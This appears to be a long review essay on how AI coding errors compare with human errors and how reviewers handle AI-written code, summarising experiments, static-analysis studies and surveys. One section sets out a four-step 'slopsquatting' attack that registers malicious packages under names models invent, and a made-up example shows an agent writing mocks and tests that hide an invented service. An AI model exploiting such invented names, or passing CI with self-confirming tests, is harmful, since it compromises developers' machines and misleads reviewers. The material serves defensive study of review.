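If people struggle to work out an error boundary, explaining it to them might help. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, as part of XAI, an explainable AI programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Participants played a small scenario in the video game StarCraft II, defending a base with two groups of marines. They could control both groups or hand one over to an AI.

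The researchers had planted failures in the AI. In certain situations, the marines it controlled would stop shooting and walk towards the enemy. This happened, for example, when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A human player would be unlikely to fail under those conditions. The AI played badly in about a third of the waves of attackers.

Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after using a tool that explained its actions. There was no evidence that playing with the AI significantly improved their understanding or performance before they used the tool, but both improved afterward. Participants chose better moments to hand over control, and many also learned to prevent the failure, for example by positioning their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left.

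Some participants understood the tool's correct explanations but rejected them because they couldn't think of a reason for the AI to fail in a way that a human never would. Others explained the AI's behaviour in human terms, saying that it was scared of the big enemies or got overwhelmed. The researchers had to add a guided tutorial, with clear examples of good and bad play, to correct these ideas.

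A software team can't count on having explanations like these. The researchers had planted the failures, so they knew what to explain and could check whether participants understood. With a coding agent, somebody has to discover the pattern first. The study is still a good reason to tell reviewers about a known fault and show them examples, even if the fault sounds implausible.

### Unexpected errors and unclear ones

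*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people trust a system less if it fails at something easy. The study involved 577 US adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. Depending on their group, they saw it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

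Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. A successful diagram earned them 50 cents. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth. They didn't see any results until the end, so they couldn't learn from their own attempts.

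More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People reacted less than the error rates alone would suggest. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate would value the chance at 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents instead of 6. (Participants might also have doubted their own instructions, or expected the new diagrams to be harder or easier.)

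People's bids did not differ significantly between those who saw errors on easy diagrams (an average of 23 cents) and those who saw errors on hard ones (25 cents, p = 0.161). Seeing several errors did not make the difficulty of the diagrams matter more. This was surprising because Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people judged a system to be less accurate if it failed on tasks described as easy.

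The researchers had also predicted that an error on an easy diagram would lower bids at least as much as two extra errors on hard ones, allowing a margin of 5 cents. The results supported this for three easy errors against five hard ones, but not for one easy error against three hard ones. The comparison isn't very informative, because two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, well within the margin.

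The study can't rule out a modest effect of difficulty. The researchers designed it to detect differences of about 5 cents, and its estimate is compatible with a difference of up to 3 cents, which is as large as the effect of two extra errors. Easy errors did reduce people's expectations of AI in a questionnaire by a small but significant amount. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

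The main comparison is also a limited test of mental models because it uses the average bid across all the new diagrams, some easy and some hard. A participant who learned the pattern perfectly could bid low on the easy diagrams and high on the hard ones, and end up with the same average as someone who learned the opposite pattern. So the lack of a difference might mean that people ignored the pattern, or that they learned it and adjusted their bids to it.

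Anthis and colleagues suggest separating alignment, which is how well a system's errors match what the user already expects, from clarity, which is how certain the user is about what the system can and can't do. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve because the user needs fewer examples, but people can also achieve clarity through experience or because the pattern is obvious. For example, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, which is unlike any person, but people know this and rely on calculators without hesitation.

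In the diagram experiment, both patterns were about equally easy to notice, which might explain why people didn't mind the stranger one. The researchers propose a follow-up in which some errors occur at random or depend on an easily missed detail, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect people to rely on the tool less when the pattern is unclear than when it is merely unexpected. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

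The Marvin game offers some support for the distinction. People don't expect an AI to fail on small circles at first, but players could learn to override it there. They made little progress when errors also occurred at random elsewhere. By the same logic, reviewers could learn to check for a bizarre mistake that a coding agent makes whenever it edits a configuration file. If the agent instead made an ordinary mistake in one of every fifty changes, with nothing to indicate which, reviewers could not learn from experience where to look.

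## Comparisons of the mistakes that AI systems and people make

Reviewers could keep their old habits if AI systems made the same mistakes as people. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as the same. Suppose an agent writes code for an online shop. It might make a mistake that people hardly ever make, such as calling a payment service that doesn't exist (a difference in type). It might make an ordinary mistake where a competent person wouldn't, such as adding incorrectly after getting the tax rules right (a difference in place). It might make ordinary mistakes in ordinary places, but more often (a difference in frequency). Or it might make the same mistakes as a person, but without the untidy code or uncertain comments that would have warned a reviewer (a difference in accompanying signals).

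### Catalogues of bugs in generated code

Early researchers mostly studied the types of mistakes. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tambon and colleagues grouped the bugs in LLM-written code into ten patterns that differ from the bugs in human-written code. The patterns include misinterpreting the task, missing corner cases, using the wrong attribute of an object, and "hallucinated objects", where the code refers to something that doesn't exist.

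Of these four, only the hallucinated object seems unlike a mistake a person would make. Missing corner cases are so common in human code that researchers plant them in review experiments as typical human bugs. Ji and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Fan and colleagues, which found that code from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, shared common mistakes with human code. The Codex code also had some odder features, such as irrelevant helper functions and names that indicated the wrong algorithm.

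Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and have since extended their search to June 2026. The studies most often reported functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. The survey attributes a substantial share of the bugs to hallucination and others to flaws in the human-written code that models learn from. Those inherited flaws should look familiar to a reviewer.

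The survey also describes a questionnaire that asked 34 practitioners and researchers which bugs in LLM-written code were hard to diagnose. They named misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, which are closer to the mistakes developers make themselves. They found most other bug patterns easy to identify, especially in an editor that checks code as they type. This counts against the idea that strange mistakes are the ones reviewers miss, since a reference to something nonexistent is strange but a tool can often flag it at once. However, the questionnaire could only cover bugs that respondents eventually noticed.

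### The same function written twice

A fairer comparison has people and models write the same thing. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares 507,044 Python and Java functions from open-source projects with models' versions of the same functions. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model of 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote a version from a short description of what the function was meant to do.

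They then ran static analysis tools, which read code without running it and flag anything that matches a rule. To compare the two languages, they sorted the defects by the kind of fix they needed, and the security weaknesses by their entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard public catalogue.

| Author | Python functions with a defect | Java functions with a defect | Python functions with a security weakness | Java functions with a security weakness |
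|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 34% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 39% | 35% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 27% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

The defect columns show no consistent gap between people and models. Qwen's code had the most defective functions in Python and the fewest in Java. In the security columns, every model's rate is higher than the human rate, though Qwen's is only barely higher in Python.

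Some of these findings are arguably not defects. Nearly half of those in human Python code came from a single rule against using parts of a class that are internal by convention, but experienced programmers often use those parts on purpose. The most common finding in all three models' Python code was an unused argument, which is an input that a function accepts but never uses. Qwen's code had 213,264 of these, compared with about 27,000 in the human code. In Java, people tended to write overly complicated logic, while the models left in debugging statements.

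The researchers conclude that people and models have distinct defect profiles, though the profiles differ largely in their proportions. Unused arguments were also the second most common finding in human Python code, and the second most common finding in Qwen's was the typically human one about internal parts of a class. Python code from people, ChatGPT and Qwen was flagged for 45 kinds of security weakness each, and DeepSeek's for 43. A reviewer used to human code would have seen nearly all of these before, but in a different mix. For example, operating-system command injection, where a user can insert their own command into one the program runs, appeared 2,243 times in the human Python code and 13,419 times in ChatGPT's.

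*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), a later paper by the same team, adds 280,518 functions in C, a lower-level language in which programmers manage memory themselves. It reuses the earlier Python and Java data, so its results for those languages are not independent confirmation. For C, the team used a newer OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, instead of ChatGPT.

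The security result partly reversed in C. Human code had 13,565 findings in the most serious categories, compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss, 6,580 for Qwen and 11,491 for DeepSeek. Half of all the security findings in human C code were buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The models' code had fewer of these but more race conditions, where something changes between the moment a program checks it and the moment it acts on it. (Qwen's low total is partly an artefact, because 16% of its C functions were empty or malformed, and the tools can't find faults in code they can't read.)

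In C code, two of the three models also had the same five most common defects as people, in a different order. The proportions again differed, with unused parameters making up 8% of the defects in human code, 12% in gpt-oss's, 22% in Qwen's and 32% in DeepSeek's.

Differences in code length complicate all these comparisons. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, averaging 6.6 lines against 12.8 in Python and 11.4 against 26.4 in C. Shorter code has less room for overcomplicated logic, so a model can avoid this typically human defect simply because its code does less. Improta and colleagues think that much of the difference is missing error handling, edge cases and input checks, in which case some of the models' worst mistakes are omissions.

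### What static analysis cannot see

Static analysis has difficulty detecting both missing lines and tidy code that does the wrong thing. Suppose the task description specifies the average of a sensor's valid readings, and the sensor reports −1 when it is broken. A function that averages all the readings, including any −1s, gives the wrong answer but passes every general rule because it has no unused arguments, risky calls or tangled logic.

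Nobody checked whether the functions in either study did what their descriptions specified. That would have required tests for nearly 800,000 functions, which don't exist. The researchers say their results concern the quality of the code as written, not its correctness. The tools also analyzed each function separately, so they couldn't catch problems that arise only when a function runs with the rest of a program.

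It is also hard to tell from these studies whether AI mistakes are of a new type. Static analysis rules are written for faults that somebody already knows about, and until recently those faults came from people. The method can therefore show that a model makes known mistakes in new proportions, but it will tend to overlook a kind of mistake that nobody has described, so the overlap between the human and AI profiles is partly a result of the method.

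Both studies also excluded defects in how a program is packaged and what it imports, because they looked at isolated functions. So they couldn't count invented software packages, a kind of AI mistake that people have described.

### Bugs copied from existing code

The strongest evidence that models make the same mistakes as people comes from cases where they reproduce specific human errors. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) selected 546 bugs that developers had fixed by changing existing lines. The bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects. For each bug, they gave a model all the code before the faulty line, asked it to continue, and compared the first line it wrote with both the faulty line and the corrected one.

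In one case, a program compares two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, and needs to trace the outline of each. The original code traced `p1` twice, a familiar copy-and-paste mistake. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when it completed the code.

Seven models each produced, on average, about 151 completions counted as correct and 149 counted as buggy. Of the buggy completions, 44% were identical to the historical bug, and for GPT-4o the share was 83%. Bug-prone lines were also harder for the models in general. GPT-4 completed 12% of them correctly, compared with 30% of ordinary lines.

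The models may have memorized the faulty code from their training data, which often includes old versions of public projects. Or the surrounding code may mislead a model as it misled the programmer. In either case, the model makes a familiar type of mistake where a person made it before, so a reviewer's experience with human code should help catch it.

The method can't measure what share of all AI mistakes are like this. It classified lines by how similar their text was to the two known versions, without running them, so a wrong line that resembled neither version would not have counted as a replicated bug. The test also started from places where people had gone wrong, so it couldn't detect mistakes that models make where people don't.

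### Invented packages

Invented packages are the best-measured example of a mistake that seems foreign to human programmers. Most programs rely on packages of ready-made code, which developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can exploit this in a few steps:

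1. The attacker asks a model a lot of programming questions and collects the names of packages that don't exist.
2. The attacker uploads a malicious package under one of those names.
3. A developer asks the same model, or a related one, for something similar and gets code that uses the name.
4. The developer installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

In slopsquatting, an attacker uploads a malicious package under a name that an AI system has invented. Before the upload, the installation usually fails, which exposes the mistake. Afterwards, the installation succeeds, and the code may pass its tests if the package also does roughly what its name suggests. The reviewer sees a plausible name in a list of dependencies. People have usually read about or used a package before they add it, so reviewers have had little reason to ask whether a package was real.

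Spracklen and colleagues made the original large measurement of how often models invent package names, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and 576,000 code samples. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that, on average, the commercial models in that study invented 5.2% of the packages they named and the open models invented 21.7%. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

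Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In November 2026 he checked the package names against the live registries, counting a name as invented if no package with that name had existed when the model produced it. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented package.

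This apparent small improvement on the commercial models of 2024 may not be real, because Churilov's new method removes false alarms that his earlier one, based on Spracklen and colleagues' lists of packages, had counted. The earlier method gives rates of about 4.6% to 6.1% for the same answers. The improvement for open models is much clearer, since DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the set, had a rate of 4.8%.

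Many of the false alarms were raised on correct code. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package that supplies it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the example of `cv2`, which comes from the package `opencv-python`. People can easily confuse the two names as well.

Some of the genuine inventions also resemble human typing errors. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 differed from a real package's name by a single character. Attackers have exploited people's typing errors of this kind for more than a decade, but the models' errors are predictable. An attacker who registers a misspelling has to wait for somebody to make it, whereas a package registered under a name that all five models invent could reach the users of four companies' products.

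Most invented names aren't shared so widely. Churilov measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of names that both invented by the number that at least one of them invented. The average was 0.22, and it was only 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which come from the same company, so the names that one of them invents are a poor guide to the names that the other invents.

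Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%) became real packages within roughly six months. At least one of these contained malware, which npm removed, though Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed.

The rate of invented packages depends heavily on the question. Raj and Sahu tested models that run on a user's own computer and found invented packages in 0% to 10% of runs on routine coding tasks, but in 40% to 73% of runs on prompts designed to provoke them. Churilov also found higher rates on questions written by an LLM than on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. Reviewers may therefore have more reason to be suspicious of dependencies in unusual code. Neither result applies directly to coding agents, which may look packages up or notice that an installation has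 failed.

### An invented service and its stand-in

An agent can invent something and then write tests that hide the invention from both itself and the reviewer. In a made-up example, a team asks an agent to show prices in the customer's currency. The agent writes code that requests exchange rates from an outside service, but it has invented both the service and the format of its replies. Because automated tests shouldn't depend on an outside service, the agent also writes a mock, a small stand-in that replies as the service would, and tests that use the mock.

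The code reads a field called `rate`, the mock supplies that field, and the price is correct in the tests. CI passes because it never contacts the real service. The first real request fails, probably after the team has released the feature.

People also write mocks that differ from the real service, for example because they misread its documentation or the service has changed. But a human author has usually seen the documentation, so when the code, the mock and the tests agree, the reviewer has some evidence that the author understood the service. The agent based all three on the same invention, so their agreement isn't evidence about the real service. The reviewer could read each file carefully, find no fault, and still approve a feature that can't work. To catch the mistake, somebody has to look the service up or call it.

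As with packages, only a small part of this mistake is unfamiliar. Mocks that don't match what they replace are an old problem, but reviewers seldom have to check whether the thing being mocked exists.

### The signals around a mistake

People's mistakes often come with warnings, and Improta and colleagues partly tested whether the same warnings work for models. They measured how predictable each function was by training a simple language model on each author's code and having it predict every token (a word or symbol) from the few before it. The score, called cross-entropy, is the average surprise in bits. A token that the model assigned a probability of one in two scores 1 bit, and one assigned a probability of one in eight scores 3. The researchers replaced names with placeholders so that the score reflected the structure of the code.

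In human code, less predictable functions had slightly more defects after adjusting for length, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.06 in the three languages. In Python, the correlation was negative for DeepSeek (−0.18) and Qwen (−0.14). Their more predictable functions had more defects because the models repeatedly wrote boilerplate that contained defects. OpenAI's models followed the human pattern.

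All of these correlations are weak. A reviewer who relied on odd-looking structure would gain little even with human code, so the reversal matters little. Length is a better clue for both human and AI code. In Java, its correlation with the number of defects was 0.55 for people and 0.54 for DeepSeek, because longer functions have more room for mistakes.

Some tools could mislead reviewers more than reading the code would. The Maintainability Index, a common measure of how easy code is to maintain, was 7 to 10 points higher for the models' code than for human code. Its formula penalizes length and branching, so a function scores higher without error handling than with it.

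These studies can't show whether models express doubt as often as people do, a difference that Schneier and Sanders considered important. Cotroneo and colleagues removed explanations and disclaimers from the models' answers, along with any warnings they contained, before analysing the code.

### How quickly the profiles change

Most of the models in the large comparisons are old, and the ChatGPT code dates from 2023. Improta and colleagues also ran a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They used 600 tasks from a set they had built to be difficult. A task qualified only if at least two of the older models had produced several findings on it, including at least one kind in common.

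| Language | Functions with a defect: people | Functions with a defect: Claude | Functions with a security weakness: people | Functions with a security weakness: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Claude's defects were about as frequent as people's and of much the same kinds, even though the tasks had been chosen because they tended to bring out the older models' faults. Claude also mostly avoided the older models' unusually short functions. Its functions averaged 99% of the length of the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C.

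The security gap persisted in Python, where it was statistically significant, but it was borderline in C and not significant in Java. The extra weaknesses included kinds that had stood out in the older models. Claude's Python code had 26 cases of command injection against 8 in the human code, and its C code had 18 race conditions against 9.

This comparison covered only one model, which had one attempt at each task and wrote single functions from short descriptions. A coding agent that edits twenty files can make many more kinds of mistakes, and the test misses the same defects as other static analysis. Still, it is the most recent direct comparison here, and it provides little evidence that a current model's ordinary coding defects differ in kind from people's. There is stronger evidence of a difference in invented items such as nonexistent packages, which are unusual in human code, and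 in a few security weaknesses that people also introduce, but less often.

Some parts of the profile have lasted longer than others, which matters to a team that wants to teach reviewers what to look for. Reviewers taught from a guide based on the older models would have learned to watch for unused arguments and command injection. By 2026, reviewers checking Claude Opus 4.8's code would still have been right to watch for command injection but would have gained little from looking for unused arguments.

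Invented packages show the same unevenness. The lowest rate among Churilov's five models (3.63%) is almost identical to the lowest rate from 2024 (3.59%), so the problem has persisted. But Spracklen and colleagues found more invented packages in JavaScript than in Python, while all five of Churilov's models invented a larger share of packages in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. A reviewer who learned in 2024 to be especially careful with JavaScript would have been focusing on the wrong language two years later.

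## Experiments and surveys on reviewers of AI-written code

Reviewers who know an AI wrote the code might look in different places or trust the code less. Researchers test this by giving people identical code labeled as either human-written or AI-written. Since only the label differs, any change in how people review comes from what they believe about the author.

### Accepting a wrong revision

On GitHub, a participant in a code review can propose a small rewrite of the code, which others can accept with one click. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 385 people review a change and accept or reject a proposed rewrite of this kind. The code was either simple or complex, the rewrite was either correct or incorrect, and a label attributed the rewrite to a person or an AI.

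People who reviewed complex code accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether reviewers accepted or rejected revisions, and there was no good evidence that it mattered more for complex code than for simple code.

The researchers had expected complexity to increase reviewers' mental load and lead them to take shortcuts, such as accepting the suggestion they were shown. The result fits that prediction whether the code was labelled as written by a person or by an AI. If agents' changes are more complex than people's, more wrong code could get through review even if its mistakes were ordinary.

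The result for the label is less conclusive than the number of participants suggests, because only those who saw an incorrect revision could wrongly accept one. If half of the participants saw one, there were about 96 of them per label. If about half of those accepted it, a difference of less than 14 percentage points between the labels would not have been statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives the direction of the complexity effect but not its size, so it's also unclear how much more incorrect code reviewers accepted because of complexity.

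### Ratings of labelled code

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) gave 447 software engineers at Microsoft the same four pieces of code to review. In the commit message, the author's short description of the change, the researchers stated either that AI had helped generate the code or that it hadn't. They also varied the author's job title between Level 1 and Principal, which is several grades higher.

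The AI label had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings of the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. The estimated effect on their ratings of the author's competence was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06).

The job title did affect the ratings. Engineers rated a Principal author 0.18 standard deviations more competent than a Level 1 author, and they rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure under the senior title. So information about an author can influence a reviewer's judgement even when it has nothing to do with the code.

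The comparison between the two labels isn't quite fair, because the job title stayed at the top of the screen with a name and a photo, while the AI disclosure was one line of text. Some engineers noticed the disclosure, since 28 of the 238 written responses to AI-labeled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 for the other code. The researchers didn't check how many of the remaining participants had noticed it.

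Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came mainly from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI tools themselves, and was almost absent among those who had. The two results are compatible, because 97.8% of the Microsoft participants used AI to generate code. The Microsoft label also described AI as a tool used by a named engineer, and reviewers might respond differently to a pull request that an agent wrote on its own.

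The main limitation of these ratings is that they don't show whether reviewers missed mistakes, since a reviewer can give two changes the same rating and miss a bug in both. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, two of them taken from the experiment on review comments by Spadini and colleagues, but Butler and colleagues don't report how many bugs the engineers found. Some participants left no comments even on buggy code, and partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one comment.

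### Where reviewers look

Early studies of machine labels found stronger reactions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 brain-imaging and eye-tracking study in which Huang and colleagues showed 37 students pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the requests labelled as the machine's slightly less often, but the "machine" was an automated repair tool from before LLMs. Also in 2020, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch was labelled as machine-written.

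A later laboratory study by Tang and colleagues comes closest to showing that a label helps. Its 28 participants, also students, checked and repaired code generated by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Those who knew that an LLM had written the code searched and verified more, and they repaired it better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a text on running such systems in practice, treats this as strong evidence for disclosure. But the participants were asked to repair the code, so they had reason to expect mistakes in it, whereas ordinary reviewers don't know whether there are any.

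Khojah and colleagues tested the effect of labelling code as AI-generated in a setting closer to ordinary review. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organizations and tracked their eyes as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to 10 minutes per file. The researchers adapted the files from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and Copilot, so people had written all the code. They labelled some passages as the output of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and varied which participants saw the label on a given passage.

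Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds for one six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read. For a more complex 25-line passage, it added 15 seconds, or 60%, which implies a rise from about 25 seconds to 40. The label made no meaningful difference for very short passages.

Khojah and colleagues also measured saccades, the eye's jumps between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label made no credible difference to saccade length, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

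That conclusion depends heavily on measuring thoroughness by the length of eye movements. Someone who rests longer on each point may be thinking harder about the code, and the paper itself cites a study in which people who spent more time looking at buggy code tended to find more bugs. But some of the extra time may have had little to do with suspicion of AI. The labels highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some switched back and forth between it and the code.

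The experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. The researchers planted faults in all four files but did not measure whether participants found them, and they told participants in advance that their performance would not be assessed.

### Two opposite ideas of how AI fails

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had changed their criteria, but in differing directions:

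- Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor readability or departures from the project's conventions. One test manager said he or she expected more logical errors from people and more quality problems from AI.
- Those who trusted AI less expected it to misunderstand what was wanted, and they concentrated on the logic. One developer thought that LLMs make a much broader range of mistakes than people, many of which would get past the tests.

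The label evidently led these reviewers to use a different mental model, but it gave them no information about how AI fails. A label could make a review worse if the reviewer's idea of how AI fails is wrong. In the earlier example of an hour's review, a reviewer who kept spending 50 minutes on expected mistakes missed 34% of the agent's mistakes. A reviewer who overreacted to the label and spent 50 minutes on unexpected mistakes would also miss 34%.

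Participants also interpreted the same feature of code differently depending on who they thought had written it. One game developer said that when a person writes strangely complex code, there is probably a reason for the effort, but in an AI-written function the complexity just looks strange. This adjustment is probably useful, since an agent can produce complicated code without that effort.

### What reviewers report

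Surveys show much larger differences than the experiments do. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least 10 AI-authored pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI.

| Response | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
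| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if doubt remained and time ran out | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review if it was unclear who owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Based on each person's two answers, 64.9% of respondents initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. For AI-authored pull requests, respondents put less weight on the author's track record and knowledge of that part of the code, and more on the expertise of whoever had prompted the AI. They were less likely to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence, and gave more priority to reading the tests, running the code and checking its context.

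Relying less on test coverage makes sense if an agent can write code and tests that share the same wrong assumption. But reviewers who rely more on their own reasoning are again limited by their mental model, because they have to think of the critical cases themselves. In the first experiment by Braz and colleagues, most reviewers of the code with the unchecked quantity apparently never thought of a negative number.

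The survey probably attracted people with strong views. The researchers found email addresses for 3,873 developers and also advertised on LinkedIn, but they received 261 responses in total, so fewer than 7% of the developers on the list answered. Asking about human and AI authors side by side may also have encouraged people to report a difference, although the questionnaire allowed them to report none.

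*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same 239 respondents, attributes some of their caution to the burden of reviewing. Respondents didn't consider AI authorship alone a reason to reject a pull request. They were willing to review an AI-written one if it was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence beyond a CI pass, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge.

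When these were missing, respondents were more likely to postpone the pull request, pass it to somebody else, audit it or reject it. A reviewer who takes it on has to work out why the change exists and whether anybody has checked it. Rahman and colleagues call this missing work "reviewability debt". It can arise even when the code is correct. It also fits the explanation that AI-written code gets less reading, because a reviewer who has an hour and spends 20 minutes working out the purpose of a change has only 40 minutes left to find mistakes.

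Practitioners who write publicly about the subject disagree more than the survey might suggest. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used LLMs to sort the claims in a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads. They then built a theory of how coding agents affect review, which describes 67 relationships between factors such as review load and reviewers' skill. The theory's central claim is that agents can make review better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organizes the work.

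Agarwal and colleagues treat their material as evidence of what practitioners argue. Their sample over-represents vocal early adopters and includes vendor promotion. They excluded academic papers to avoid confusing beliefs with measurements. They propose their theory as a source of hypotheses for others to test.

### How reviewers can be stricter and catch no more

The survey respondents say they trust AI-authored pull requests less and block them more often when in doubt, yet in the experiment by Singh and colleagues the label had no detectable effect on which revisions people accepted. Both findings can be true, partly because the studies made different comparisons. The survey respondents were presumably comparing the AI-authored and human-authored pull requests they see, which may also differ in size, explanation and how well the respondents know the submitter. In the experiments, only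 the label differed. A reviewer could therefore be right to distrust the typical AI pull request and also right to ignore the label when the code is identical.

The survey's question about blocking also starts from a reviewer who already has a doubt. A plausible mistake may not raise one. Suppose that reviewers notice something suspicious in 20% of defective changes and approve the rest, and that, when they do have a doubt, they block as often as the survey respondents said they would:

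- With human authors, they block 0.2 × 19.4%, or 3.9%, of the defective changes.
- With AI authors, they block 0.2 × 43.9%, or 8.8%.

Reviewers are more than twice as strict with AI-written code, but this stops only about 5% more of the defective changes. An experiment with 385 participants would probably not detect a difference that small.

Researchers on visual search would call blocking more often when in doubt a change in criterion, and noticing more mistakes a change in sensitivity. A stricter criterion also leads reviewers to block more sound changes that they have doubts about. Singh and colleagues could have detected a large shift of this kind because they counted both rejections of correct revisions and acceptances of incorrect ones, but they found no good evidence that the label affected either.

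People may also be poor judges of their own behaviour. Khojah's participants said they had read AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't clearly support this. Butler and colleagues cite another eye-tracking study of pull requests in which every participant looked at the author's picture but only 2% reported doing so. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, errors on easy tasks lowered people's stated expectations of AI without significantly changing what they paid to use it.

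The surveys still give better evidence of which pull requests a maintainer will postpone or refuse to look at than a short experiment does, but weaker evidence of whether a maintainer who reads the code will find the mistake.

### What a label should include

Rahman and colleagues report that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and that 51% of those policies required contributors to disclose AI use. Some coding agents, including Claude Code, now by default add a line to commit messages naming themselves as co-author.

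*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that one pull request may combine a human-written framework, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs, so a single label can hide these differences. It advises teams to decide which review decision the label should inform, then label the smallest unit that will keep its label through the team's workflow. It also recommends measuring whether reviewers behave differently and repair more, since a team could label every change without improving any review. Once nearly all changes carry the same label, it no longer helps reviewers decide which ones to read slowly.

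The prompt may be more useful than the label. In the study by Khojah and colleagues, 14 participants used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code matched it, seven treated it as documentation that helped them understand the code, and two did both. Using the prompt as a requirement lets a reviewer find some mistakes without knowing how AI usually fails. In the kernel case, for instance, the maintainer could have asked whether anyone had told the model to remove the `__read_mostly` annotation. This wouldn't help if the prompt was wrong or too vague to check against. Khojah and colleagues recommend storing prompts as metadata that reviewers can open when they want them, because prompts left in code comments clutter the files.

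### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have planted typically human and typically AI mistakes in otherwise matched code and compared how often reviewers find them. Existing studies each cover part of this design. Singh and colleagues varied the label and whether the revision was correct, but not the kind of mistake. Khojah and colleagues planted faults but did not score whether reviewers found them, and Butler and colleagues reported ratings.

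Such an experiment would need four versions of each change, one for each combination of mistake type and label. Each explanation would then predict a different pattern of detection rates. The numbers below are made up to illustrate these patterns.

| What is true of reviewers | Human mistake, human label | AI mistake, human label | Human mistake, AI label | AI mistake, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
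| They overlook AI mistakes, but the label corrects this | 50% | 35% | 45% | 45% |
| They overlook AI mistakes regardless of the label | 50% | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| They read AI-labelled code less closely | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
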